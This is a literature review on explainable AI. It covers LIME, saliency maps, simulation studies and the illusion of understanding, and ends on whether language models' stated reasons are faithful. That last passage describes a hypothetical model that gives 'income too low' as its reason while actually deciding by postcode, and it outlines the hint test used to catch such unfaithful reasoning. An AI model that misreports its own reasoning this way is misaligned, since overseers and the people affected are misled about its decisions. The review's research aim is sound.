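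On this view, LIME idealizes a complicated system in much the same way. Its formula is simple enough to understand and leaves out features that make little difference to the case. It also focuses on small changes, which an applicant is more likely to be able to make. So the formula may still be useful even though it works differently from the system and sometimes gives a different result.

This is a good answer to the claim that an imitation can never provide understanding, but it does not show that any particular explanation succeeds. Supporters of the comparison accept that current methods can contradict one another and be manipulated. Idealization helps only if the omissions do not matter to the user's question and the user knows the account is simplified. The ideal gas law meets both conditions in ordinary use, because the forces it ignores usually have little effect on the result and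 physicists know when to switch to a more accurate equation.

Whether an omission matters depends on who the explanation is for. If the lender truthfully tells a refused applicant that a lower debt ratio would have been enough, and adds that it has left out other factors, the applicant knows most of what they need to reapply, but an auditor would still need to know about the postcode.

The clean rules in Lakkaraju and Bastani's experiment fail for a similar reason. The students had to decide whether to deploy the system, and the rules left out the race and gender criteria that would have changed most students' minds. The experiment also indicates that a general warning is not enough, because the students knew that the rules showed only correlations but had no way of knowing that the system used race. People who use the ideal gas law know what it leaves out, and users of an AI explanation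 need to know what the explanation leaves out.

Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring (2025) argue in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* that doctors can benefit from these explanations even though they only approximate a system's reasoning. They acknowledge an experiment in which even empty explanations produced about as much trust as real ones. But they cite a study in which radiologists looking for lung lesions in chest X-rays were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the system provided saliency maps than when it did not. They also cite evidence that post-hoc explanations can help people predict how a system's output will change when the input changes.

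The radiology result is good evidence that an approximate explanation can be useful. It also fits Fok and Weld's argument about verification, since the doctor can check the highlighted area for a lesion. The result therefore does not show that the doctor understood the system, and it gives little reason to expect the same benefit from a risk score.

Hatherley and colleagues also suggest combining post-hoc explanations with "institutional explanations", which cover, for example, how the developers designed the system and what they did to avoid bias. Together with evidence that the system is reliable, these explanations could justify a doctor's decision to follow its advice. That seems reasonable, but much of the justification would come from the evidence of reliability, which would be just as strong without the post-hoc explanation.

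They also ask why critics hold AI explanations to a higher standard than human ones, which are often biased too. One answer, from the argument about commitments, is that a hospital can expect doctors to act consistently with the reasons they give and can challenge them if they do not.

Hatherley and colleagues agree with Babic and Cohen on one important point: a good justification for a decision may not be the real reason for it. They describe a manager who rejects a proposal for lack of money but really fears that it would affect their own job. Finding the money would not change the manager's mind. Medical explanations can fail in the same way. If a doctor wrongly tells a patient that blood pressure caused a high risk score, the patient may work for months to lower their blood pressure and find that the score has not changed.

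## Do explanations help users predict the system?

Hatherley and colleagues defend approximate explanations partly because some help people predict how a system will behave. Researchers have tested this since the early 2010s by asking people to predict a system's outputs or describe how it works. Explanations helped in some tests, but the gains depended heavily on the kind of explanation and the case. Several of the largest gains may have come from something other than a better mental model.

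### A music recommender and a game-playing agent

Kulesza and colleagues ran two early studies with music recommenders. In the first, from 2012, a human instructor taught people how the system chose songs. The participants learned many of the details, and those who understood the system better were also better at steering its recommendations.

In their 2013 study, Kulesza and colleagues replaced the instructor with written explanations that varied in soundness and completeness. They recruited 17 people with no background in computer science and played each person up to eight songs the system had picked for them. After each song, a researcher asked why the system had recommended it. Participants' scores, on a scale from 0 to 10, reflected the number of correct statements they made about the system minus the number of incorrect ones.

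Participants whose explanations were both highly sound and highly complete took three of the top four scores, although the researchers had expected the most detailed explanations to overwhelm people. Sound but incomplete explanations led to some of the lowest scores. The best participant scored only 8.4. Everyone assumed at some point that the system used information it did not have, such as the singer's tone of voice, even though they all had a full list of its inputs. Each group had only four or five people, so the differences between groups are only suggestive. The scores also measure what people could say about the recommender, not whether they could predict its next song.

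In *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020) measured both. Their 124 participants, none of whom had taken an AI course, watched an agent play a simple war game that it had learned by trial and error. Before each of the agent's 14 decisions about what its tank should attack, participants clicked on the target they expected it to choose. They then saw its choice, and some also saw an explanation. One group received saliency maps showing which objects had influenced the agent. Another received reward bars showing the points it predicted for each option, broken down by source, such as damage to an enemy fort. A third group received both, and a fourth received neither.

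At the end, participants described how the agent worked, and the researchers marked the descriptions against four principles, such as "maximise the score" and "attack enemies, not friends". Only the group with both explanations scored significantly higher than the group with none. The reward bars also showed that the agent greatly overestimated the risk of damaging its own side. Only eight people noticed this, and all of them had seen the bars. But people who saw the bars reported significantly higher mental demand than people who saw only saliency maps.

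The prediction results were less encouraging. At three of the 14 decisions, participants with both explanations did worst and participants with neither did best. At one of them, a participant without explanations correctly reasoned that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health, while a participant with both tried to weigh several factors and chose the wrong target. The bars did help when the agent ignored an enemy tank that was threatening a friendly city. Many participants without the bars expected the agent to defend the city. No group's predictions clearly improved during the game.

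An explanation can improve people's descriptions of a system without making them better at predicting it. One likely reason is that knowing an agent's goal is not enough to predict its next move. Someone may understand that the agent's goal is to score points and still not know which target it predicts will yield the most.

### Predicting a classifier before and after explanations

People can learn a lot about a system by watching it, so a fair test has to separate the effect of the explanation from that of seeing more examples. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) did this by testing people before and after they saw explanations. It compared five methods on systems that classified text or tables of data. One was LIME. Another, the prototype method, explained a decision by comparing the case with a typical example. The fifth combined the other four.

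They used two kinds of test. In forward simulation, as *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) describes it, participants studied 16 examples with explanations, then predicted the system's output for new cases without explanations. In counterfactual simulation, they saw a case with its output and explanation, then predicted what the system would do if the case were slightly different. In the first test, the loan officer would study 16 explained decisions and then predict the decision on a new applicant. In the second, the officer would read why the system refused someone and predict whether it would still refuse them with a lower debt ratio.

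Hase and Bansal found clear evidence of a benefit in only two cases. LIME helped people predict systems that used tabular data, and the prototype method helped in the counterfactual test. The other methods may have had effects too small for the experiment to detect, but large benefits were evidently rare. The LIME result matters for the dispute over post-hoc explanations because it shows that a formula that only approximates a system can teach people something about it, at least when the inputs are meaningful quantities like those in a loan application.

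Highlighting parts of an image has a weaker record. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* cites a study in which highlighting did not help people predict how a system would answer questions about pictures.

### Altered images, text and graphics

*GANterfactual* (Mertes, Huber and colleagues, 2022) used counterfactual images to show which features a system used to classify an image, not just where they were. The system classified chest X-rays as showing pneumonia or not, relying on cloudy areas in the lungs. A second program altered each X-ray just enough to change the classification, for example by making a cloudy lung look clear.

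The 118 participants, nearly all without experience in health care, predicted the system's answer for 12 X-rays. One group saw counterfactual images, and two groups saw saliency maps made by different methods. People who saw the counterfactual images predicted the system more accurately, by about one and a half standard deviations. They were also better at describing what the system looked for. The study had no group without explanations, so it cannot show whether the saliency maps helped at all.

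The advantage in prediction may be partly an artefact. Participants could look at the altered image while making each prediction, and it nearly always showed the opposite classification. Anyone who knew that cloudiness meant pneumonia could therefore work out that the system had classified the original as pneumonia if the lung became clearer, and as normal if it became cloudier. The descriptions are better evidence, because participants wrote them after the last X-ray and had to name the feature themselves.

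Hein, Ullrich and colleagues (2025), in *What kind of technology transparency do users appreciate?*, compared written and graphical explanations in an online experiment with 293 people. Participants imagined using a weather app to decide whether a lemon tree could stay outside overnight, and a sleep-tracking app that advised them to get up earlier. Some saw only the forecast or advice. Others also saw either a short text or a graph with the same information. In the weather app, the text gave the forecast's margin of error in degrees, and the graph showed it as a band around the predicted temperature.

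The researchers then asked participants to choose the best of four descriptions of how each app worked. The text raised the share of correct answers by about 24 percentage points compared with no explanation, and by 13 points compared with the graphs. The graphs' advantage over no explanation was not statistically significant. This is useful evidence for designers of everyday apps, but the measure is limited. Participants answered only one question per app, and those who had just read a sentence about how the app worked may have recognised the matching description without being able to predict anything the app would do.

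### How people read a saliency map

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, propose a theory of how people interpret saliency maps that could help to explain why the maps so often fail. In their theory, people start by assuming the system will answer as they would. When they see a saliency map, they compare it with the map they would have drawn to justify each possible answer. They then shift their prediction towards the answer whose imagined map looks most like the real one.

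The theory expresses this shift with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief in light of evidence. For an image x, a map e and a possible answer c,

P(c | e, x) = P(e | c, x) × P(c | x) / (the sum of the same product over all possible answers).

P(c | x) is how likely people think answer c is before they see the map. P(e | c, x) measures how well the map fits that answer, and it falls exponentially as the map becomes less similar to the one people would have drawn:

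P(e | c, x) is proportional to exp[−λ × (1 − similarity)].

Similarity runs from 0 to 1, and λ sets how strongly people react to a mismatch.

Suppose a photograph shows a toaster with a quill pen beside it. Before seeing a map, people think there is a 70 per cent chance the system answered "toaster" and a 30 per cent chance it answered "quill". The map highlights the pen. Its similarity to the map people would draw is 0.8 for "quill" and 0.2 for "toaster". If λ is 3, the map fits "quill" about six times as well as "toaster", because exp(3 × 0.6) ≈ 6. The estimated chance of "quill" rises from 30 to about 72 per cent.

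Yang and colleagues tested the theory with 89 photographs, 59 of which an image classifier had misclassified. Participants predicted which of two labels the classifier had given each photograph. The analysis included 41 participants who saw no maps and 46 who did. Other participants marked the regions they considered important for each label, which provided the imagined maps that the theory requires.

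The theory predicted how often people would guess the system's answer for each image, and its predictions had a strong correlation of 0.86 with the actual results. However, the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and part of the correlation comes from the starting beliefs, which they took directly from the group without maps. In a comparison they had planned, the full theory predicted people's answers significantly better than the starting beliefs alone. People therefore seem to interpret maps by comparing them with their own expectations.

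This habit makes maps useful for spotting errors but less useful otherwise. Maps raised the share of correct predictions by 14 percentage points when the system was wrong and lowered it by about three when the system was right. For 33 of the 89 images, people predicted the system worse with the map than without it. The theory explains how a faithful map can make predictions worse. If a system correctly recognises a toaster mainly from the kitchen worktop around it, the map looks wrong to people, and they conclude that the system gave some other answer.

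Whether maps help overall also depends on how often the system makes mistakes. At the rates in this experiment, the gain on errors and the loss on correct answers would cancel out for a system that was right about 82 per cent of the time. For a more accurate system, maps would on average make people slightly worse at predicting it, although they would still help people predict its errors. The estimate is rough because the loss on correct answers was small.

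In principle, designers could use the theory to identify misleading maps before showing them to users. For now, this requires people to draw their own maps for every image, which is practical for an experiment but not for a product.

### First impressions that resist correction

In *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) found that people often kept assuming an AI thought as they did, even after an explanation contradicted this. The assumption would do little harm if people dropped it at that point. The paper reports lessons from a DARPA research programme on explainable AI, in which the researchers paired experienced players of the strategy game StarCraft II with an AI helper. Players could decide when to hand over some of their soldiers to it.

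The researchers had deliberately given the helper odd weaknesses. For example, it stopped attacking if there was an enemy in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of soldiers. Players were used to reliable AI opponents in commercial games, and some dismissed the helper as terrible after a few failures. Others talked about it as if it were a person, saying it was "scared of the big enemies". Some understood a correct explanation but still rejected it, because no human would fail that way.

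More intensive teaching helped. Participants read explanations aloud and reflected on their meaning while an experimenter guided them through several examples. They also saw clear contrasts between the helper's good and bad performances. Their mental models and game results improved after the explanations, while the researchers found no evidence of significant improvement without them. Some players learned to lure enemies out of the bottom left of the map so that the helper would keep fighting. Planning around the helper's weakness in this way is stronger evidence of understanding than a correct answer on a test. However, few people will receive an hour of guided practice with a new system, so the result shows what explanations can achieve under favourable conditions.

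### Letting users rewrite the explanation

Users who find an explanation unreasonable might understand it better if they could change it. In *Editable XAI*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested this with 43 university students and three tasks: predicting incomes, house prices and heart disease. To create a conflict, they taught participants a guideline rule from one part of the data and trained the system on another part.

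All participants saw the system's reasoning as a decision tree. One group could only read it. A second group could rewrite the rules, and the system then changed to follow them. A third group could also ask the software to improve their rules. In each task, participants predicted the system's output for 20 cases, first without the tree and then with it. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions.

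| Task | Read only: without tree, with tree | Rewrite: without tree, with tree | Rewrite with software help: without tree, with tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 66.6, 77.1 | 80.6, 87.5 | 81.4, 91.9 |
| House prices | 61.6, 61.9 | 82.5, 89.6 | 80.6, 87.6 |
| Heart disease | 60.5, 74.4 | 89.2, 92.8 | 84.4, 93.9 |

Participants who could rewrite the rules predicted the system much better, even with the tree hidden. Chen and colleagues attribute this to active learning, since people tend to remember things better when they have produced them. But editing changed the system as well as the participants' beliefs about it. One participant explained, "I know the rule well because I created it." The study cannot separate the two effects, but asking people to edit the rules and then predict the original system would help.

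Editing the rules also changed the system's accuracy. On the kind of data it had learned from, accuracy was 78.9 per cent for the read-only group, 59.8 per cent after participants rewrote the rules and 69.9 per cent when they had software help. On data that matched the guideline rule, editing raised accuracy from 49.5 per cent to over 70 per cent. Editing is therefore a good idea when users know something the system has missed.

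The house-price trees agreed with the underlying system in about 97 per cent of cases, so anyone who followed the branches carefully should have predicted nearly every output. In the read-only results, however, participants with the tree in front of them predicted only 61.9 per cent of outputs correctly, no better than without it. One complained that it made no sense for extra bedrooms to lead to a low price. Like the StarCraft players, some participants may have understood the rule but not believed it.

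### Showing users the inside of a language model

Language models are harder to predict because their behavior can shift during a conversation without any obvious change in tone. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) built a chat window that displays some of the model's internal activity for six traits, including empathy, toxicity and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

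To measure a trait, the researchers prompted the language model to behave in two opposite ways, such as sycophantically and honestly. They recorded its activations, the numbers that the network computes as it processes text, and subtracted the average for one behavior from the average for the other. The result is a direction v in the space of possible activations. If a is the model's activation at the end of a user's message, just before it replies, then

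trait score = (a · v) / ‖v‖².

The score is high when the activation points strongly in the direction of the trait.

In the experiment, 246 people each had two ten-minute chats. Nobody saw any scores in the first. In the second, one group again saw none, another saw a fixed chart based only on the chatbot's initial instructions, and a third saw a chart that updated after every message. Participants rated the chatbot on all six traits before and after each chat. Their error was the typical distance between their ratings and the trait scores:

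error = √[the average of (rating − trait score)² over the six traits].

Both charts reduced the error modestly, by 0.36 standard deviations on the main measure, which compared people's final ratings with the average scores over the whole conversation. The updating chart did better than the fixed one on this measure, but the difference was not significant when the researchers compared the ratings with the scores at the start or end of the conversation.

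The main problem is that the chart showed the same scores the researchers used to grade participants' ratings. Karny and colleagues reply that participants could not just copy the answer, because they had to judge the whole conversation rather than a single moment. This only partly answers the objection, because the updating display kept a history of each trait, from which a participant could estimate the average. A stronger test would hide the chart and ask people to predict how the chatbot would behave in a new conversation.

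The scores may also not always be right. One participant asked for advice on making friends and gave the chatbot the highest possible rating for empathy. The replies seemed supportive, but the empathy score was negative throughout. Karny and colleagues count this as the participant's mistake. It could be, if the replies didn't reflect the model's internal state, but the score could also have failed to measure empathy. The researchers showed that the scores closely tracked how much of each trait the chatbot was instructed to show. But their human raters checked the instructions, not the replies in the participants' conversations, so we can't tell from the study which interpretation is correct.

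### Where simulation accuracy misleads

Someone can achieve high simulation accuracy without understanding the system. If a system is right 95 per cent of the time, a radiologist who always made the correct diagnosis could predict its output with 95 per cent accuracy just by assuming that it would agree. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, people without maps made a similar assumption, expecting the system to be right in 73 per cent of cases. Mertes and colleagues guarded against this problem by choosing six X-rays that the system had classified correctly and six that it had misclassified, so anyone who always predicted the correct diagnosis would score only 50 per cent.

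The same problem affects tests without human participants. Studies with people are hard to run at scale, so some researchers now ask language models to read the explanations and make the predictions. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these models can bypass the explanation. For example, a model that can solve the task by itself may predict the output correctly without using the explanation. Researchers can check for this by giving the model the same cases without the explanations.

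People can also rely on a false rule that usually works, like the loan officer's belief about income. Researchers can expose such a rule by asking people for their reasons, as Anderson and colleagues did with every prediction. Researchers can also choose cases where the rule gives the wrong answer, but only if they already suspect what the rule is.

An explanation can also reveal the system's output. If each explanation of a loan decision began with "Refused" or "Approved", the officer would predict every decision correctly without learning anything about the reasons. Real explanations can reveal the output less obviously, as the altered X-rays probably did. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* mentions an experiment in which people predicted a system's output from the explanation alone, and some explanations were useful for this. Such a test measures how well an explanation communicates the output,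 not how well it shows how the system works.

Forward simulation avoids the leak by removing the explanation before the test. This makes the test stricter, perhaps too strict for some purposes. A doctor who will always have the explanation on screen does not need to remember what they learned from it. But a user who must predict what a system will do before it acts needs a mental model that works without the explanation.

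The hardest problem is that average scores barely measure how well users predict rare failures. Suppose the lender's system mishandles one application in a hundred, and the officer predicts all the others correctly but none of these. The officer's simulation accuracy is 99 per cent. A test with 20 randomly chosen applications would include none of the mishandled ones about four times out of five, so the officer would usually get a perfect score. If the explanation was meant to help the officer catch such failures, that score would hide the fact that it had not done so.

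Druce and colleagues found a real example when they trained an agent to play the video game Amidar. The agent seemed to dodge enemies skilfully, sometimes turning into a side street at the last moment. But when the researchers made small changes, such as removing enemies or marking part of the board as already visited, its score collapsed. It had memorised good moves for familiar situations and had no general strategy. Someone who believed it was avoiding enemies might have predicted its behaviour well in ordinary play but very badly after any of these changes.

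Counterfactual simulation is better suited to finding such mistakes, because users predict what the system would do if something were different. Someone still has to choose the right changes to test. In the StarCraft study, the researchers knew where the helper would fail because they had planted the weaknesses themselves. Developers of a real system don't have a list of its weaknesses, but they can at least report results separately for each kind of situation, as Anderson and colleagues did. In their data, explanations helped at some decisions and hurt at others, and these effects would have cancelled out in an overall average.

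## Do explanations make users feel they understand when they do not?

Good prediction tests are hard to design, so researchers often ask users how well they understand a system. The answers can be badly wrong. Explanations tend to make users feel they understand more, but users who then see their test results often decide they knew less than they thought. Experience with AI only partly protects against this overconfidence. There is less evidence on explanations with no content, and much of it concerns trust or compliance instead of understanding.

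### The illusion of explanatory depth

Many people believe they know how a zip works until they try to explain it. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002). Their participants rated how well they understood various devices and natural phenomena, tried to explain them, and then consistently gave themselves lower ratings. The illusion is stronger for causal knowledge, such as how a crossbow works, than for facts like the names of capital cities or procedures like baking.

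Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, describe four likely reasons people think they understand something when they do not. They overestimate how well they will remember what they have seen. They mistake being able to name a thing's parts for knowing how the parts work together. They have no clear idea of what a complete explanation would include, and they rarely practise giving one. A feature attribution chart seems especially likely to cause the second mistake. A loan officer who has seen debt ratio and postcode at the top of a chart can name both without knowing, for example, whether a favourable postcode makes up for a high debt ratio.

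Meyers, Budge and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion of understanding. Someone who struggles to explain a zip might lower their rating of how well they understand a speedometer too, perhaps because the attempt makes them more modest in general. Because a fall in someone's rating does not show exactly what they failed to understand, researchers also have to test what people understand about an AI system.

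### The illusion in a loan system

Chromik and colleagues did both. Participants played private lenders on a fictional website and saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with a system's estimate of the risk of default. The system combined the votes of 100 decision trees and used seven facts about each applicant. The explanations came from SHAP, the feature-attribution method. Red cells marked facts that had raised the estimate, and blue cells marked facts that had lowered it. For one applicant, having three or more dependents had lowered the estimate by 7 percentage points from a baseline of 32 per cent. Participants could also call up new requests, or edit an imaginary one and see how the prediction changed.

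The researchers ran the study twice, once with 40 people while a moderator supervised by video, and once with 107 online workers who took part alone. After exploring the explanations, participants described in their own words how the system worked, answered eight questions about its predictions, and saw how they had done. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 after each step.

| When participants rated themselves | With a moderator | Online, alone |
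|---|---|---|
| Before any explanation | Not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After describing the system | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After answering the test questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The explanations significantly raised the online group's ratings. Yet that group correctly answered only 2.66 of the eight questions on average, and the moderated group 2.85. Guessing would have produced 1.86 correct answers.

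Describing the system significantly lowered people's ratings of their own understanding only in the moderated group, whose members spent almost 11 minutes on it, while the online group spent under 7. Answering the test questions did not significantly lower ratings in either group, so people evidently did not notice how many they got wrong. Seeing their test results lowered ratings in both groups. By the end, the online workers rated their understanding lower than they had before seeing any explanation.

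These numbers do not show exactly how overconfident people were, because the ratings and the test used different scales. The researchers had told participants that a 4 meant understanding which features mattered more than others. Someone could honestly give that rating and still fail to place an applicant's risk in the correct one of five bands, which most of the questions required. Participants also took no test before seeing the explanations, so they may have learned something from them. The clearest sign of an illusion is that 63 per cent of the moderated group and 72 per cent of the online group finished with a lower rating than they gave after exploring the explanations. However, a bad mark could lower anyone's confidence, so an illusion is not the only possible cause.

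Six participants thought aloud, and their comments suggest where the false confidence came from. One quickly decided that credit history affected the prediction regardless of anything else, then found an applicant for whom this was not true. Others remembered fragments, such as "self-employed in rural areas are high risk", and missed that another feature, such as gender, had also played a part. Participants could follow the explanation of a single request but made mistakes when they generalised from a few. An explanation can therefore make people feel they understand the whole system when they understand only some of its decisions.

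### Explanations with nothing in them

An experiment in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) suggests that giving a reason can make people more likely to agree to a request, even when the reason explains nothing. An experimenter asked people at a photocopier to let them go first with five pages. When the experimenter gave no reason, 60 per cent agreed. When the experimenter added "because I have to make copies", 93 per cent agreed, about as many as when the reason was being in a rush.

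The effect disappeared when the favour was bigger. When the experimenter had 20 pages to copy, 24 per cent of people agreed with or without the empty reason, but 42 per cent agreed when the reason was being in a rush. People seem to have paid more attention to the reason when agreeing inconvenienced them more. A refused loan applicant has much more at stake than someone waiting for a photocopier, so the experiment gives little reason to expect that an empty explanation would satisfy the applicant.

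Researchers call such reasons "placebic", after the placebo in medicine. The lender's version might be "We refused your application because our system did not approve it." Eiband, Buschek and colleagues tested the idea on AI in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019). They found that placebic explanations can affect trust about as much as real ones, according to Spillner, Ringe and colleagues in *My, my, how can I resist you?* (2023).

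Spillner and colleagues tested explanations that had plenty of content, all of it invented. They asked 80 people whether each of ten old Eurovision songs had come first or last in the contest. Participants heard a short clip, read the lyrics and made their choices, then saw the predictions of a fictitious AI called "ABBA-cadabra". The researchers generated these predictions from the participants' own answers so that exactly half would be right.

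Half the participants also received explanations. For each song, the researchers picked a line of the lyrics at random and had ChatGPT write an explanation as if that line had mattered most. Some explanations included praise for the singer's delivery or the tempo, although participants had been told that the AI had learned only from artists' names, countries and lyrics.

The explanations did not make people noticeably more likely to follow the AI. Seven of the 40 people who saw explanations changed at least one answer to match the AI's prediction, compared with ten of the 40 who saw none. Those who saw explanations reported slightly more trust, but only 31 people completed the trust questionnaire. Neither difference was statistically significant.

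This result counts against the strong claim that any fluent explanation will persuade people, but it does not show that invented explanations are harmless. With groups this small, the true effect on the share of people who changed an answer could plausibly be anything from a fall of about 25 percentage points to a rise of about 10. The group given explanations was also better at the task before seeing any predictions, with 70 per cent of its choices correct against 63 per cent, so its members had less reason to change their minds. Everyone had already committed to an answer, which may have made them reluctant to give it up.

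The written comments are more worrying. Only two of the 23 people who said how plausible they found the explanations called them implausible. Nobody pointed out that the AI could not have known about a singer's delivery, and two people concluded that it had considered the melody or the instruments. The explanations apparently gave them a false mental model without persuading them to follow the advice.

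These experiments provide little evidence about whether people felt they understood. The photocopier study measured whether people complied with a request. Spillner and colleagues measured trust and whether people changed their minds, but left out the part of their questionnaire about how understandable the system seemed.

### The promise of an explanation

Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak (2025) found in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency* that merely believing an explanation is available can make people think they understand an algorithm. In their account, people who could look up how the algorithm works feel empowered and more in control of it, and mistake that feeling for understanding. The illusion can then lead them to rely on the algorithm without good reason.

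If a lender put a button marked "How we decided" beside every loan refusal, some applicants might feel that they understood the system without ever pressing it. This is a purer case of pseudo-transparency than an empty explanation, because the page behind the button could be completely faithful and its content would still play no part in the effect. A company or regulator therefore couldn't learn how many people understood the decisions by counting how many came with an explanation. It would also need to know how many people opened the explanation and what they took from it.

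### Data scientists who trusted the charts

*The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* argues that even scientists are prone to the same illusion, and two studies have tested whether people who build AI systems are overconfident.

In the first study, *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists examine a system that predicted who earned more than $50,000. Each used one of two popular tools that chart how a system uses its inputs. One was SHAP, and the other displayed a type of system simple enough for people to see each input's effect separately. The researchers built six common problems into the exercise. For example, they changed the ages of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which made the predictions jump at that age.

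Only four of the 11 participants showed any suspicion about the ages. On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems, yet rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant noticed the jump at 38 and accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right".

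Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared the most important. These participants had less confidence in the system, but they found the explanations about as reasonable, and the system about as ready for use, as the other participants did. Across the whole survey, about two thirds rated the system favourably for deployment.

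MIT Technology Review's *Why asking an AI to explain itself can make things worse* (2020) reported that false confidence persisted even when the explanations made no sense. The deployment ratings fit that account, but it omits the drop in confidence in the system, which shows that the content of the charts affected participants' judgments. The drop also shows that the survey was large enough to detect some effects, although it could easily have missed a small change in how reasonable the explanations seemed.

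Harmanpreet Kaur told MIT Technology Review that the researchers had not expected participants to make up stories to explain away odd patterns in the data. One participant with rearranged charts described a married, college-educated man or woman in a full-time job and concluded that the predicted high income made sense. This account of why such a person might earn well would have sounded just as sensible whichever features the system had used. Sevastjanova and El-Assady warned about this rationalization, and here it occurred in people whose job is to find such faults.

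Depending on the chart, between 2 and 6 per cent of participants could accurately say what its scores represented, and about half did not understand it at all. Those who had worked with machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and were more cautious about deployment.

### When the tools made practitioners less accurate

Unlike the first study, the second included a group without interpretability tools. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, gave 119 practitioners similar income data and five multiple-choice questions about the data and the system. The group without tools had no ready-made explanations and had to write code or search for suitable methods. Four other groups each had a tool, two with fixed charts and two with interactive features.

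The group without a tool answered 59 per cent of the questions correctly. The groups with tools answered 41 to 44 per cent correctly but were more confident in their answers. They spent three to five minutes on the questions, while the group without a tool spent about 20. The researchers conclude that people settled for an understanding that seemed good enough. Participants with fixed charts often said the charts matched common sense, which gave them little reason to look further.

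Interactive features did not improve accuracy. Participants found that the interactive tools took more effort to use than the fixed charts, and some complained of too many colours, words and buttons. These results weaken the case for Lai, Carton and Tan's proposal that users should learn by editing inputs and watching the prediction change, though a simpler tool with guidance might do better.

The experiment does not show that every explanation reduces understanding. Some wrong answers were ones that a quick look at a chart would suggest, so the test was good at identifying people who took the charts at face value. The group without a tool also read more documentation and wrote more code, which may explain its higher score. But in ordinary use people choose how long to spend with a tool, and if charts make them stop early, that is still a drawback.

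This time, experience with machine learning did not make participants less likely to settle for a plausible answer. But those who had spent more hours with interpretability tools were a little less likely to choose the wrong answers that the charts suggested. The two studies indicate that expertise helps people read an explanation but does not reliably make them question it.

### What a survey can measure

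The two studies of data scientists suggest that researchers can't correct for people overrating their understanding by subtracting a fixed amount. In the 2020 survey, people who were more confident that they understood the charts also read them more accurately (correlation 0.49). In the 2024 experiment, people who were more confident in their answers tended to be less accurate (correlation −0.25). The questions differed, and the second figure partly reflects the group without a tool, which was less confident and more accurate. But developers make the same comparison when deciding whether to add an explanation, and in this case relying on a survey of users' confidence would have led them to choose the wrong option.

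*Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* (Rehman, 2026) relies entirely on self-reports. In this survey, 342 AI users in South Korea each chose a system they had used and rated statements about it from 1 to 5. Those who considered their system more explainable also tended to say that they understood it better. Rehman theorizes that explanations help users form mental models but, as Rehman acknowledges, the study did not measure mental models. It also did not record which systems people chose, so nobody could check whether they understood them.

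People who had all used something like the lender's "financial profile" panel, with income at the top, could have produced the same results. Those who found the panel clear would have said, wrongly, that they understood the system.

The survey also asked people whether their trust matched their system's performance. Those who trusted their system more were much more likely to say the two matched. Rehman notes that they may have felt sure of their trust even if it was excessive. The link between explainability and felt understanding was more than three times as strong among people who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI, but the survey cannot show whether they learned more from explanations or were more confident that they had.

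A satisfaction survey therefore cannot distinguish mental-model alignment from pseudo-transparency, because users may say "I understand" in either case. The loan officer might even rate the "financial profile" panel above a faithful explanation because the panel looks more familiar.

John-Mathews (2021), in *Critical empirical study on black-box explanations in AI*, also concluded from a representative panel of consumers that post-hoc explanations tended to give partial and biased information and could divert users' attention from what mattered. John-Mathews recommends testing what people do with an explanation as well as asking what they think of it. Hein and colleagues used both kinds of measure in their study of weather and sleep apps.

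Researchers can make the two measures directly comparable by asking users how many test questions they expect to get right:

overestimate = expected score − actual score.

Suppose the officer expects to predict 9 of 10 decisions after either explanation, but gets 9 right with the faithful one and 6 with the panel. The overestimate is then 0 with the faithful explanation and 3 with the panel. The test has to include cases where the officer's false rule about income gives the wrong prediction, or it will not detect the overestimate.

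Surveys remain useful for finding out whether people can tolerate using an explanation, as the complaints about the interactive tools show. Testing people can also help them judge their own understanding. In the study by Chromik and colleagues, 85 per cent of the moderated group and 69 per cent of the online group agreed that the procedure had helped them do this. That is also a self-report, but their ratings of their understanding had moved in the direction that their test scores justified.

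## Do language models' stated reasons match how they reached the answer?

A chatbot can give fluent reasons for any answer and elaborate whenever asked, but users can learn how the system works from these reasons only if the reasons are accurate. Suppose the lender switches to a language model that refuses some applicants because of their postcodes, but writes "income too low" in its reasoning trace each time. The more traces the loan officer reads, the more certain they will become that income decides every application.

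Experiments show that language models' stated reasons often leave out something that changed their answer, though estimates of how often vary widely. The reasons still carry some information, and early evidence suggests that models can report on parts of their own processing.

### The hint test

Researchers rarely know the true reason for a model's answer, so they plant one and see whether the model reports it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes the usual procedure:

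1. Researchers ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option C.
3. If the answer changes to C, they conclude that the hint influenced it.
4. They check whether the reasoning trace for the changed answer mentions the hint.

acknowledgement rate = (changed answers whose trace mentions the hint) / (all answers the hint changed).

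If a hint changes 40 answers and the trace mentions it for 10 of them, the rate is 25 per cent.

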